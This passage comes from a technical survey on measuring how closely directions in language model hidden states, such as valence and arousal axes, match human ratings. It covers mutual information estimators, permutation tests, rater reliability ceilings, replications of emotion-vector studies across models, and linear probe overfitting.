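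Human ratings need some preparation for this method. The average of five raters on a five-point scale can take only 21 values, so many texts will tie, which makes the neighbour counts wrong. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise. They also found that the method failed on a very skewed distribution until they took logarithms. Researchers can do the same with skewed scores, because taking logarithms doesn't change the true mutual information.

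If the ratings are categories, such as pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, the distance between two ratings has no clear meaning. Ross's version handles this case. For each text, we find the distance in score to the $k$-th nearest text with the same label, then count the texts with any label within that distance, $m$. If $N_y$ texts share the label, the text contributes

$$\psi(N) - \psi(N_y) + \psi(k) - \psi(m)$$

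With 15 texts in each of three categories, we would have to search about nine of a text's nearest neighbours to find three with the same label by chance. If six are enough, the text contributes 0.34 nats (0.49 bits) to the estimate. In Ross's simulations, this method was far more accurate than binning unless the bin size happened to suit the data, and $k = 3$ worked well throughout.

### A lower bound from predictions

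Another approach is to predict the ratings and measure how well the predictions do. We train a model $q$ that takes a score and gives a probability for each rating category, then test it on texts it hasn't seen. Its log-loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(y\mid s)$, where $y$ is the rating people actually gave. Pimentel and colleagues use the fact that no model can have an expected log-loss below the true remaining entropy, so that

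$$I(S;Y) \ \ge\ H(Y) - \text{log-loss}$$

The gap between the two sides of the inequality measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In the earlier example with 200 sentences, a model that gives an 80% chance to the side the score points to has a log-loss of 0.72 bits, and the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.28 bits. A model that gives 90% is overconfident, and its bound falls to 0.21 bits. At 99% the bound is −0.34 bits, which is still correct but useless, since mutual information can't be negative.

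The bound requires the log-loss to be measured on new texts, because a flexible model can memorise the ratings of its training texts and get a log-loss far below the true entropy on them. Even on new texts, the measured log-loss is only an estimate of the expected log-loss. The 80% model's log-loss is 0.32 bits on each sentence it gets right and 2.32 bits on each one it gets wrong, so with 45 test sentences the standard error is about 0.12 bits. The estimate of 0.28 bits would then be a little over two standard errors from zero.

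Comparing two lower bounds can also mislead. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information hidden states from BERT, an early language model, contain about a word's part of speech in eleven languages. They made the same estimate for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's states can't contain less information than fastText's vectors, since they identify the word and also reflect its context. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by up to 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to imperfect probes trained on limited data. When two directions are tested on 45 ratings, the higher bound may likewise belong to the direction whose ratings were easier to model.

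Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object more generally to using a probe's loss to measure information. They found that such measures can depend strongly on the scale and complexity of what the probe predicts, and may not track the true mutual information even in simple cases. This seems less of a concern for a single score and a few rating categories, because we can plot the predicted probabilities and compare them with the data.

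### Telling a result from chance

A permutation test shows how large an estimate chance alone would produce. We shuffle the ratings among the texts, which breaks any link with the scores but keeps both sets of numbers the same, and recompute the mutual information. After repeating this $B$ times, we count the shuffles whose result is at least as high as the real one, $b$, and report

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

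The test accounts for the bias because the shuffled data have it too. If the researcher chose the layer or the number of bins by looking at the ratings, they have to choose again in the same way for each shuffle.

For the four sentences in the first example, $p$ depends heavily on the statistic. Their ratings have 24 possible orders, and the real order gives a higher correlation than any other, so $p$ is 1/24, or about 4%, if we count each order once. But if each sentence has its own bin, the plug-in mutual information is 2 bits for all 24 orders, so $p$ is 1.

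With 45 texts, we can estimate the cut-off without shuffling. By Wilks' theorem, when scores and ratings are unrelated, $2N$ times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(a-1)(b-1)$ degrees of freedom. For 5 by 5 bins, the mean of that distribution is 16, which again gives a bias of 0.26 bits. The top 5% of estimates starts at 0.42 bits, though the real cut-off is probably somewhat higher because the combinations of bins hold so few texts. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to pass the usual two-sided 5% test with 45 texts, and in the Gaussian case it corresponds to only 0.07 bits. Correlation can therefore detect much weaker links than binned mutual information when the relation is roughly a straight line.

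A permutation test gives a probability but not a corrected size for the relationship. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the average over shuffles, $E$, and rescales the result so that a perfect match still scores 1:

$$\text{adjusted} = \frac{\hat I - E}{H(Y) - E}$$

Adjusted mutual information is common in work that compares ways of grouping the same items. Suppose our 45 texts give an estimate of 0.60 bits when the scores and the ratings are each split into five equal bins. Dividing by the ratings' entropy of 2.32 bits suggests that the score removes 26% of the uncertainty in the ratings. But unrelated variables would give 0.31 bits on average, and subtracting this from both the estimate and the entropy lowers the result to 14%. With this adjustment, unrelated variables average zero, and individual results can be negative.

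Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around the estimate. They draw 45 texts at random from the original 45, allowing repeats, and recompute the statistic. They do this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. This works reasonably well for a correlation, but with plug-in mutual information it adds the bias a second time, because each draw is a small sample from an already small sample. We can estimate the bias by subtracting the original estimate from the average bootstrap estimate, then subtract twice that bias from both ends of the interval. A typical draw also contains only about 29 different texts, and the copies have a distance of zero from each other, which ruins nearest-neighbour estimates. Drawing smaller samples without repeats avoids the copies, but the interval then needs rescaling to the full sample size.

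An uncorrected bootstrap interval for plug-in mutual information will also rarely include zero, since the estimate can't be negative. The interval therefore can't replace the permutation test.

It also helps to test the estimator on data whose true mutual information we know. For instance, we can draw 45 pairs from a Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.72, which has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, and repeat this a few thousand times. The average error shows the bias, and the spread of the estimates shows how far off a single study could be. A second run with a correlation of zero shows what estimates to expect when the variables are independent. Kraskov and colleagues tested their estimator this way on several distributions. On one of them, their results disagreed seriously with published values, which approached zero in a case where the two variables are clearly related. They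 couldn't explain the disagreement, but the published values seem more likely to be wrong.

### The limit set by the raters

Even a perfect direction can't match human ratings exactly, because part of each average rating depends on which people happened to give it. Reliability is the share of the variance in average ratings that would recur with a fresh group of raters. If we call it $\rho$, and the direction's scores follow the recurring part exactly, then

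$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho} \qquad\text{and}\qquad I_{\max} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho)$$

where the second formula assumes Gaussian scores and ratings. With a reliability of 0.8, a perfect direction reaches a correlation of 0.89, or 1.16 bits. A direction with a correlation of 0.72 then has 81% of the highest possible correlation but only 45% of the highest possible mutual information. Both percentages describe the same result, so it helps to report the ceiling itself.

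More raters raise the ceiling. When we average $m$ raters, the part they share stays the same and the variance of their independent noise shrinks by a factor of $m$. If a single rater has reliability $\rho_1$, this gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_m = \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_1 + (1-\rho_1)/m} = \frac{m\,\rho_1}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_1}$$

For a single-rater reliability of 0.4, the formula gives these ceilings:

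| Raters per text | Reliability | Highest correlation | Highest mutual information if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.37 bits |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.16 bits |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.58 bits |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 2.04 bits |

Setting $m$ to 2 in the formula also converts a correlation between two halves of the raters into the reliability of the whole group. Warriner and colleagues' split-half values were .914 for valence and .689 for arousal. If these are plain correlations between halves, the full averages have reliabilities of about .96 and .82. A model's correlation with those averages can then be at most .98 for valence and .90 for arousal. If a model matches arousal less well, part of the reason may be that people agree on it less.

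Averaging removes only the noise that differs between raters. If the raters all misread a word in the same way, their mistake counts as reliable, and a model that doesn't share it will agree somewhat less with the ratings. Reliability also depends on the texts. A set of 45 words that are all close to neutral will have lower reliability than the thousands in the published norms, because the raters' noise is about the same but the real differences between the words are smaller.

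Past a certain point, money is better spent on more texts than on more raters per text. Suppose we can afford 1,080 ratings, and the direction would have a correlation of 0.8 with perfectly reliable ratings. With 45 texts and 24 raters each, we would expect a correlation of 0.78 with a standard error of about 0.06. With 180 texts and six raters each, the expected correlation falls to 0.72, but the standard error falls to about 0.04 and the bias of the 5 by 5 estimate falls from 0.26 to 0.06 bits. No formula can make up for the missing texts, but we can correct for the lower reliability by dividing the correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$.

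### One score or the whole hidden state

The estimates so far use a single number per text. Some researchers instead estimate how much information the whole hidden state has about a rating, which is much harder. Forty-five texts will have 45 different hidden states, so the plug-in estimate again equals the entropy of the ratings, and nearest-neighbour methods don't scale to thousands of dimensions. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid these problems by training a network to compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then counting how often codes occur together. The number of codes limits how high the estimate can be, so they compare results only within the same experiment.

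A bigger difficulty is that we already know the answer in theory, because of Pimentel and colleagues' result that hidden states contain exactly as much information about a label as the text does. To see why, write $X$ for the text and $h(X)$ for its hidden states. If different texts have different hidden states, we could in principle recover the text with the inverse function $h^{-1}$. Applying the data-processing inequality twice then gives

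$$I(Y;X) \ \ge\ I\big(Y;h(X)\big) \ \ge\ I\big(Y;h^{-1}(h(X))\big) = I(Y;X)$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all the quantities are equal. This argument doesn't depend on what the model learned. If we gave each sentence its own random vector, those vectors would also contain all the information the sentences have about pleasantness. So the mutual information of the whole state can't show that a model represents valence, even if we could measure it perfectly.

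One objection is that nobody could read pleasantness off random vectors without a list of which vector belongs to which sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They say researchers who prefer simple probes probably care about how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition, which they call V-information. We first choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest expected log-loss that any of its members can reach:

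$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

V-information is how much this falls when the predictors can see $X$, compared with when they have to guess without it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If the family includes every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them. Someone without the key can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the messages increases their V-information, although processing can't increase mutual information (the data-processing inequality). In the same way, a later layer of a language model can have more V-information about valence than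 an earlier one, even though it can't have more mutual information.

Mutual information can be much higher than the information a linear model can use. In the earlier example, where the rating is the square of the score, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, but a linear model predicts the rating no better with the score than without it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

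Xu and colleagues show that V-information is proportional to $R^2$ times the variance of the ratings when the predictor is linear with Gaussian noise of fixed variance. With one score per text, $R^2$ is the square of the Pearson correlation. Correlation therefore already measures the information such a predictor can use, although squaring it loses the sign.

The result always depends on the chosen family of probes, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the dispute. Some prefer linear probes because a complex one may find features that the model doesn't use. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one gives a looser bound on mutual information. Others report accuracy and complexity together. For a named direction, the case for a restricted probe seems strong. Calling a direction "valence"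 makes a claim about how one number ranks texts, so a complex probe on the whole hidden state would test a different claim.

Limiting the family also makes estimation easier, because a simple predictor has less room to overfit. Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$ for suitable families, but their worst-case bound is of little use for small samples. For linear predictors with inputs and ratings of length at most 1, the bound with 45 texts is 4.7 nats at 90% confidence, though the V-information itself can't exceed 0.5 nats. Lowering the bound to 0.05 nats would take about 400,000 texts. Actual errors are usually far smaller than the bound, and the log-loss on new texts, with its standard error, gives a much better idea of their size.

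## How closely have directions matched human ratings so far?

In recent studies of language models, the best directions for valence correlate with human ratings at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Correlations for arousal are lower and much less consistent. Most of these studies cover only emotion, but Kozlowski and colleagues tested a wider range of concepts on 28 scales, including kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard.

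### Single words on 28 scales

Kozlowski and colleagues used ratings from an online survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales. Each person saw only some of the combinations, so about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens. They dropped 12 scales that nearly duplicated others, had too few antonym pairs, or drew ratings too varied to average reliably, such as liberal–conservative. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

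Each direction came from ten antonym pairs in the embedding layer, so nothing was fitted to the ratings. A word's score was the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the direction. In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlations with the ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across scales. The correlations were moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

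Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong match, given how much measurement error subjective ratings contain. That seems fair for the scales with correlations near 0.7 but not for those near 0.3, because averaging 24 raters removes most of the error. Even if a single rater's reliability were only 0.2, the average would have a reliability of 0.86, and a perfect direction could reach a correlation of 0.93. With 301 words, the standard error of each correlation is also at most about 0.05, so measurement and sampling error don't explain why the weakest directions match the ratings only loosely.

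The 28 scales overlap a lot. In the semantic differential studies of the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues reduced ratings on dozens of scales to three dimensions with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same dimensions recurred in many countries. Evaluation is close to valence, and activity to arousal.

The embeddings have a structure similar to the survey's. When Kozlowski and colleagues ran PCA on the words' 28 scores, the first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with about 16% expected for 28 unrelated scales and 301 words. In the Gemma models, the first component is clearly evaluation, and the third is roughly activity, with excited–calm and fast–slow among its main scales. The second matches potency poorly. Its main scales are blank–colorful and bland–savory, and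 its extreme words run from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The survey's second component is also ambiguous. Passive–active and slow–fast contribute most to it, but its extreme words ("lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army") suggest power.

Scales that correlate in human ratings tend to correlate in models too. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales, both in the survey and in Gemma 3 12B's scores. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82. The cosines between the directions agreed with the survey correlations at 0.76, so the pattern doesn't come only from the choice of words to rate.

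Some researchers try to remove such overlap by whitening, which rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues take this as evidence that the overlap is part of what the words mean to people. Another possible reason for the drop is that whitening magnifies the directions along which embeddings barely vary, and these may be mostly noise.

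Overlap between directions also causes side effects when researchers change an embedding. In one example, Kozlowski and colleagues asked a model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". When they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of the embedding's length, the model became more likely to answer "kind". Across all pairs of directions, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. They averaged ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. A direction called "kind" may therefore match kindness ratings partly because it tracks general goodness, which makes the name harder to justify.

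### Emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B

In September 2026, Hollowell tested directions from a later layer of Gemma 2 27B, where hidden states also reflect the surrounding text. Hollowell was replicating work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). They did not release their code or stories, so Hollowell generated new stories from their published prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, without naming the emotion. Hollowell read a sample of 300 and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, though nobody else checked these judgements. The rest of the method has four steps:

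1. Run each story through Gemma and average its hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
2. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, then subtract the average over all emotions. This gives 171 emotion vectors.
3. Find the components that account for half the variance in 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, and remove them from every emotion vector.
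4. Run PCA on the 171 vectors.

Hollowell chose layer 31 of 46 in advance, because Sofroniew and colleagues had used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and the second for 13.4%, compared with about 27% and 14% in Claude. The first component runs from "terrified" and "hysterical" to "optimistic" and "kind", and the second from "nostalgic" and "serene" to "playful" and "outraged".

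The steps described so far use no human ratings. The ratings come from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. The correlations use only the 45 terms that are also among the 171 emotions.

| | Human valence | Human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Second component | −0.02 | 0.67 |

The low correlations off the diagonal matter as much as the high ones on it, because if both components had mixed valence and arousal, each would have correlated with both sets of ratings. The 95% bootstrap intervals are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings reached either observed correlation, so $p$ is about 0.0002, the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles can give.

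For Claude, Hollowell cites correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal on the same 45 emotions. Both lie inside Gemma's intervals, so even the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could be chance. The intervals account only for variation in which emotions were among the 45. Using different stories could also change the result. So far, all the stories are fiction written by the same model.

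### Why arousal doesn't count as replicated

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation of 0.67 is almost identical to Claude's 0.66. Hollowell required each axis to remain stable when the number of emotions or the layer changed, and only valence did.

If PCA uses only the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171, arousal no longer matches the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal did not match that component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This is probably because the second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. PCA ranks components by variance, so a small change in the data can swap or blend two that are nearly equal.

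The match also varies by layer. The correlation of the second component with arousal changes sign several times before layer 27, then stays positive and peaks at 0.74 in layer 38. The correlation with valence is much steadier, at about 0.45 to 0.55 in the early layers and an average of 0.735 across layers 27 to 34.

Despite the changes of sign, Gemma's hidden states still seem to contain information about arousal at layer 26. The best combination of the second and third principal components correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.71 there, compared with 0.41 for the second alone. At layer 31, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.67. The combination has a slight advantage because its weights are fitted to the ratings, but that could hardly explain the gap at layer 26. However, the narrower claim that the second principal component is an arousal axis fails.

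This also explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who built their valence and arousal directions from 27 emotions. Hollowell reports that single components in their study correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but none correlated with arousal above 0.54. They reached a correlation of 0.87 for arousal only by fitting a direction to ratings. A similar fit in Gemma reaches 0.89, so the two studies disagree much less than their PCA results suggest.

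The correlation also depends on which human ratings are used. Gemma's second component correlates with arousal at 0.67 in the 1977 ratings, 0.64 in Mohammad's lexicon (which covers 161 of the 171 emotions) and 0.50 in the norms of Warriner and colleagues. The arousal ratings in the Warriner norms have a reliability of about .82, and correcting for this raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.55. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as which emotions the norms cover or how the raters understood the question.

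### How much is already in the embeddings

A story about a frightened character probably contains many words associated with fear, so the average of its word embeddings might reveal the emotion without any further processing by the model. Hollowell tested this by replacing every hidden state with the token's embedding and repeating the other steps on the same stories.

| Correlation with human ratings | Embeddings | Layer 31 |
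|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Valence, neutral components kept | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Arousal, neutral components kept | 0.28 | 0.62 |

For valence, the embeddings explain 23% of the variance in the ratings, and layer 31 explains 52%. Word choice alone can therefore account for almost half of the match, so the embedding baseline is a stricter comparison than a permutation test.

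Other parts of the structure are also present in the embeddings. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.96 there and 0.99 at layer 31. The full set of cosines between emotions in the embeddings is about as similar to the set at layer 31 as the sets in the first 12 layers are.

Hollowell concludes that arousal is different and that the network has to build it. With 45 emotions, a correlation of 0.18 can't be distinguished from zero. But this baseline tests only the second component, and arousal can be spread over two, as we just saw. A fairer test would also try combinations of the embeddings' components. Until someone does that, it's safer to say only that the embeddings' second component isn't a clear arousal axis.

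### Where the vectors peak in ordinary text

The correlations above compare averages over 1,200 stories with ratings of single emotion words, so they don't show whether a vector can locate emotion in a particular sentence. Hollowell scored 25.1 million tokens from 47,274 documents, including web text and conversations with chatbots, and looked for the highest-scoring token for each emotion.

Of the 171 emotion vectors, 90 peaked on a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, compared with about 52% for the emotion vectors, so the emotion vectors did only slightly better than chance. Of the 90, 36 peaked on numbers, many of which were digits in the labels that replace people's names in one collection of conversations, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed".

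Among the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 in total contained the emotion's own name, but the highest score fell on that word in only nine of them (6%). Similar emotions also tend to share peaks. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors, 320 in total, contain only 72 different peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their top 20 passages.

However, the passages around the peaks are usually emotionally appropriate. Each vector's own stories also score higher on it than ordinary text does, by at least one standard deviation and typically two. We would expect some gap because the vectors come from those stories. Averaging scores over a passage seems better than using the single highest token, which is a poor guide to where the emotion is. A peak on a name or a comma isn't necessarily an error, though. Hollowell cites earlier work which found that language models partly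 summarise sentiment at such positions.

Hollowell also tested whether the scores of emotion vectors that point in similar directions rise and fall together in ordinary text. Across 14,535 pairs of emotions, the cosine between two vectors agreed with the correlation between their scores at 0.907. Two nearly parallel directions will give nearly the same scores on almost any text, even if they have nothing to do with emotion, so this high agreement is limited evidence that the vectors track emotion.

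### The same test, layer by layer

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* applies a similar method to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and gives results for nearly every layer. It uses the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each. Each model wrote one set of stories, and both models processed both sets. The human ratings come from Mohammad's 2018 lexicon.

The table gives the correlation of the first component with valence at the best layer and at two-thirds depth, the position used for Claude and Gemma 2. It also gives the best correlation of the second component with arousal. Layer numbers are in brackets.

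| Model | Stories by | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (23) | 0.69 (21) | 0.21 (1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 (31) | 0.57 (21) | 0.45 (26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (13) | 0.02 (28) | 0.20 (40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (16) | 0.10 (28) | 0.43 (36) |

At their best layers, all four combinations come close to Claude's 0.81 for valence, though choosing the best of 31 or 40 layers inflates the result. At two-thirds depth, Apertus-8B still matches human ratings fairly well, but Gemma-4-E4B shows almost no match. A researcher who tested only that layer would have concluded that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence axis, even though searching every layer would have produced a better match than Claude's.

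In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation drops suddenly between layers 16 and 17, from 0.83 to 0.14 on the model's own stories and from 0.75 to 0.13 on Apertus's stories. The model has probably not lost the information about valence, since the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors hardly changes between these layers. Valence may have moved to another component, as arousal did in Gemma 2, but we can't check this by correlating only the first component with valence.

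Apertus-8B shows the opposite pattern. Its correlation with valence stays very low through the first half of the network, then climbs steeply, from 0.31 to 0.62 between layers 19 and 20 on its own stories. PCA gives each component an arbitrary sign, but every correlation in the published tables is positive, so readers can't tell from the tables whether a component changes direction from one layer to the next.

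For arousal, the choice of stories matters more than the choice of model. Both models do at least twice as well on Gemma's stories as on Apertus's, so the gap isn't explained by each model doing best on its own stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* suggests that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but doesn't test this. If that is right, a low correlation with arousal could mean only that the stories varied too little in how calm or excited they were.

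Seemingly small choices of method can matter even more. Hollowell cites a study of emotion vectors in small language models (Jeong, 2026), which found that differences in implementation can reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03. This is one reason the Gemma 2 replication copied every published setting of the Claude study. Hollowell also ran the model at higher numerical precision, which hardly changed the emotion vectors (the average cosine between the two versions was above 0.9999).

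### Fourteen models and nine stories

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, needed far less text. They wrote one short story for each of nine emotion classes and had language models produce 50 paraphrases of each story. For each class, they averaged the second-to-last layer's hidden states at the last token. They ran PCA on the nine averages and chose the sign that made joy positive.

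They repeated this in 14 language models with between 560 million and 32 billion parameters. In seven of them (six sizes of Qwen3, plus Mistral-7B), the first component correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence. The correlation was lower in newer Llama and Gemma models, and too weak to detect in three older small models. The correlations above 0.85 aren't directly comparable with the 0.72 in Gemma 2 because the human data are different.

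The direction also works on text unlike the stories. Radwan and colleagues used the direction from Qwen3-4B to score sentences from movie reviews, without training on any reviews. It separated positive from negative sentences with an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples. Qwen3-4B also holds information about sentiment outside this direction. A probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.909, and it still reached 0.907 after the researchers removed the direction and retrained the probe.

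The valence axes of the six Qwen3 models agree with one another at 0.995, whereas those of models from different families agree at only 0.585. Models with such different axes can still each match human ratings well. Two sets of scores can each correlate with the same ratings at 0.85 but with each other at only 0.45, if they err on different items. Similar correlations with human ratings therefore don't show that two models have the same valence axis.

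Arousal was again less robust than valence. Radwan and colleagues report that their method recovers valence from text, images and recordings of brain activity, but arousal only from images. The image result comes from a vision model, so it doesn't show that a language model has an arousal direction.

### Comparing whole maps of emotion

The studies above all look for arousal in one component at a time, except when they fit a combination of components to ratings. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing the layout of all the emotions at once. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the hidden states and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two, so emotions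 that are easier to tell apart are farther apart.

They then arranged the emotions on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible, and rotated and rescaled it to fit human valence and arousal norms, which cover 17 of the emotions. They measured the fit as the share of variance in the human norms that the model's map accounts for. In a permutation test with 2,000 shuffles, the match was significant at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, including all of Mistral's last 14.

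Since the map can rotate, it doesn't matter which component tracks arousal, but the test also can't show that any one direction is correctly named. A map that matched valence closely and arousal poorly might still pass. Neighbouring layers also have similar hidden states, so 36 significant layers are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments.

Choi and Weber also used only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B, which were probably the clearest examples. They asked the model about emotion before recording its hidden states. The maps may resemble human ones less when a model reads the same kind of text for another purpose.

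### Categories, typicality and mutual information

Studies in this area use mutual information much less often than correlation. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used mutual information to compare more than 40 language models with human categories such as furniture and birds. Its 1,049 items come from three psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people also rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin).

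Shani and colleagues clustered the items by the similarity of their embeddings or hidden states in each model, using as many clusters as there were human categories. The adjusted mutual information between clusters and categories averaged about 0.45 for embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which was as good as or better than models 100 times its size.

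These values can't be read as percentages of correctly sorted items. They also don't test a direction, since clusters aren't ordered from less to more. For typicality, where people gave graded ratings, Shani and colleagues used Spearman correlation instead. They scored each item by the cosine between its vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", which makes the name's vector a kind of concept direction.

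The results were much weaker. BERT's embeddings reached 0.38, while those of most models built to generate text, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, stayed below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories were worse at ranking items within them, so a model can separate birds from furniture without ranking birds as people do.

The same could happen with valence. Much of a correlation of 0.72 could come from the gap between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, even if the direction ranked the emotions within each group poorly. Separate correlations for pleasant and unpleasant emotions would show whether this is the case.

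None of the six main studies compared here measures mutual information between a direction's scores and graded human ratings. Only Shani and colleagues use mutual information with human data, and they use it for categories. Kozlowski and colleagues, Hollowell, Radwan and colleagues, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* use correlations, while Choi and Weber use the fit between maps. Outside these six, Heidari and colleagues used mutual information with graded ratings of models' responses, but the ratings came from another language model.

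This probably matters less for valence than for arousal, which tends to rise towards both ends of the valence scale. Hollowell found a weak form of this curve in Gemma 2, where an emotion's distance from the middle of the valence component has a correlation of 0.24 with its score on the arousal component. The 161 emotions in Mohammad's lexicon would be enough for a basic test, because sorting the scores and the ratings into three bins each would give a bias of only about 0.02 bits.

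## When does a linear probe overfit the ratings?

A linear probe overfits when it matches the ratings of its training texts in a way that doesn't carry over to other texts. With 300 rated words and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a probe can generally match the training ratings exactly, even after someone shuffles them among the words. A perfect fit on the training data is therefore no evidence that the hidden states track the concept.

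To see why, put the hidden states in the rows of a matrix $H$ and the ratings in a list $y$. The probe needs weights with $Hw = y$, which is 300 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no word's hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

$$w = H^\top\left(HH^\top\right)^{-1}y$$

and it works for any list of 300 numbers.

Probes with fewer weights also overfit, but less. If each of $n$ words has $p$ numbers that are unrelated to its rating, an unpenalised probe still has an average $R^2$ of $p/(n-1)$ on its training data. With 30 principal components and 300 words, this average is 0.10, or a correlation of about 0.32. With ten components and 45 words, it is 0.23, or a correlation of about 0.48.

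### Penalties and held-out words

The usual first defence against overfitting is a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. Along a principal component where the training data have a total squared spread of $d^2$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the probe's weight to a fraction $d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$ of its unpenalised value. With $\lambda = 100$, a component with a squared spread of 900 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with a squared spread of 10 keeps 9%. This helps because a probe needs large weights to use components that barely vary, and it can most easily fit noise along those components. The penalty reduces overfitting but doesn't measure how much remains.

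To measure that, we need words the probe wasn't trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, we split the 300 words into five groups of 60, train the probe on four groups and use it to predict the ratings of the fifth. We do this five times, leaving out a different group each time, and then correlate the predictions for all 300 words with their ratings. If we shuffle the ratings, this correlation is close to zero.

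The correlation on held-out words can be slightly negative. Leaving out a highly rated word lowers the average rating of the remaining words, which lowers the probe's prediction for the left-out word. If we leave out one word at a time and use a penalty so strong that the probe only predicts the training average, the correlation is exactly −1. A modest negative correlation in a small sample may therefore mean only that the probe learned nothing.

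We have to hold out items that test the claim we want to make. Suppose the 300 items are sentences, ten for each of 30 words, and every sentence has the rating of its word. A random split will put sentences with "funeral" in both the training and the test data, so the probe can memorise the word's rating. This would work just as well if we shuffled the ratings among the 30 words. Holding out all ten sentences for a word prevents this, and makes clear that the dataset has only 30 independent ratings. If the texts are stories on a limited set of topics, holding out whole topics tests whether the direction predicts ratings on new ones.

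The best cross-validated result among many penalties slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because the same held-out words are used to choose the penalty and to test the probe. Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second loop inside the first. The inner loop chooses the penalty using only the training words, and the outer loop tests the probe on words not used to choose it.

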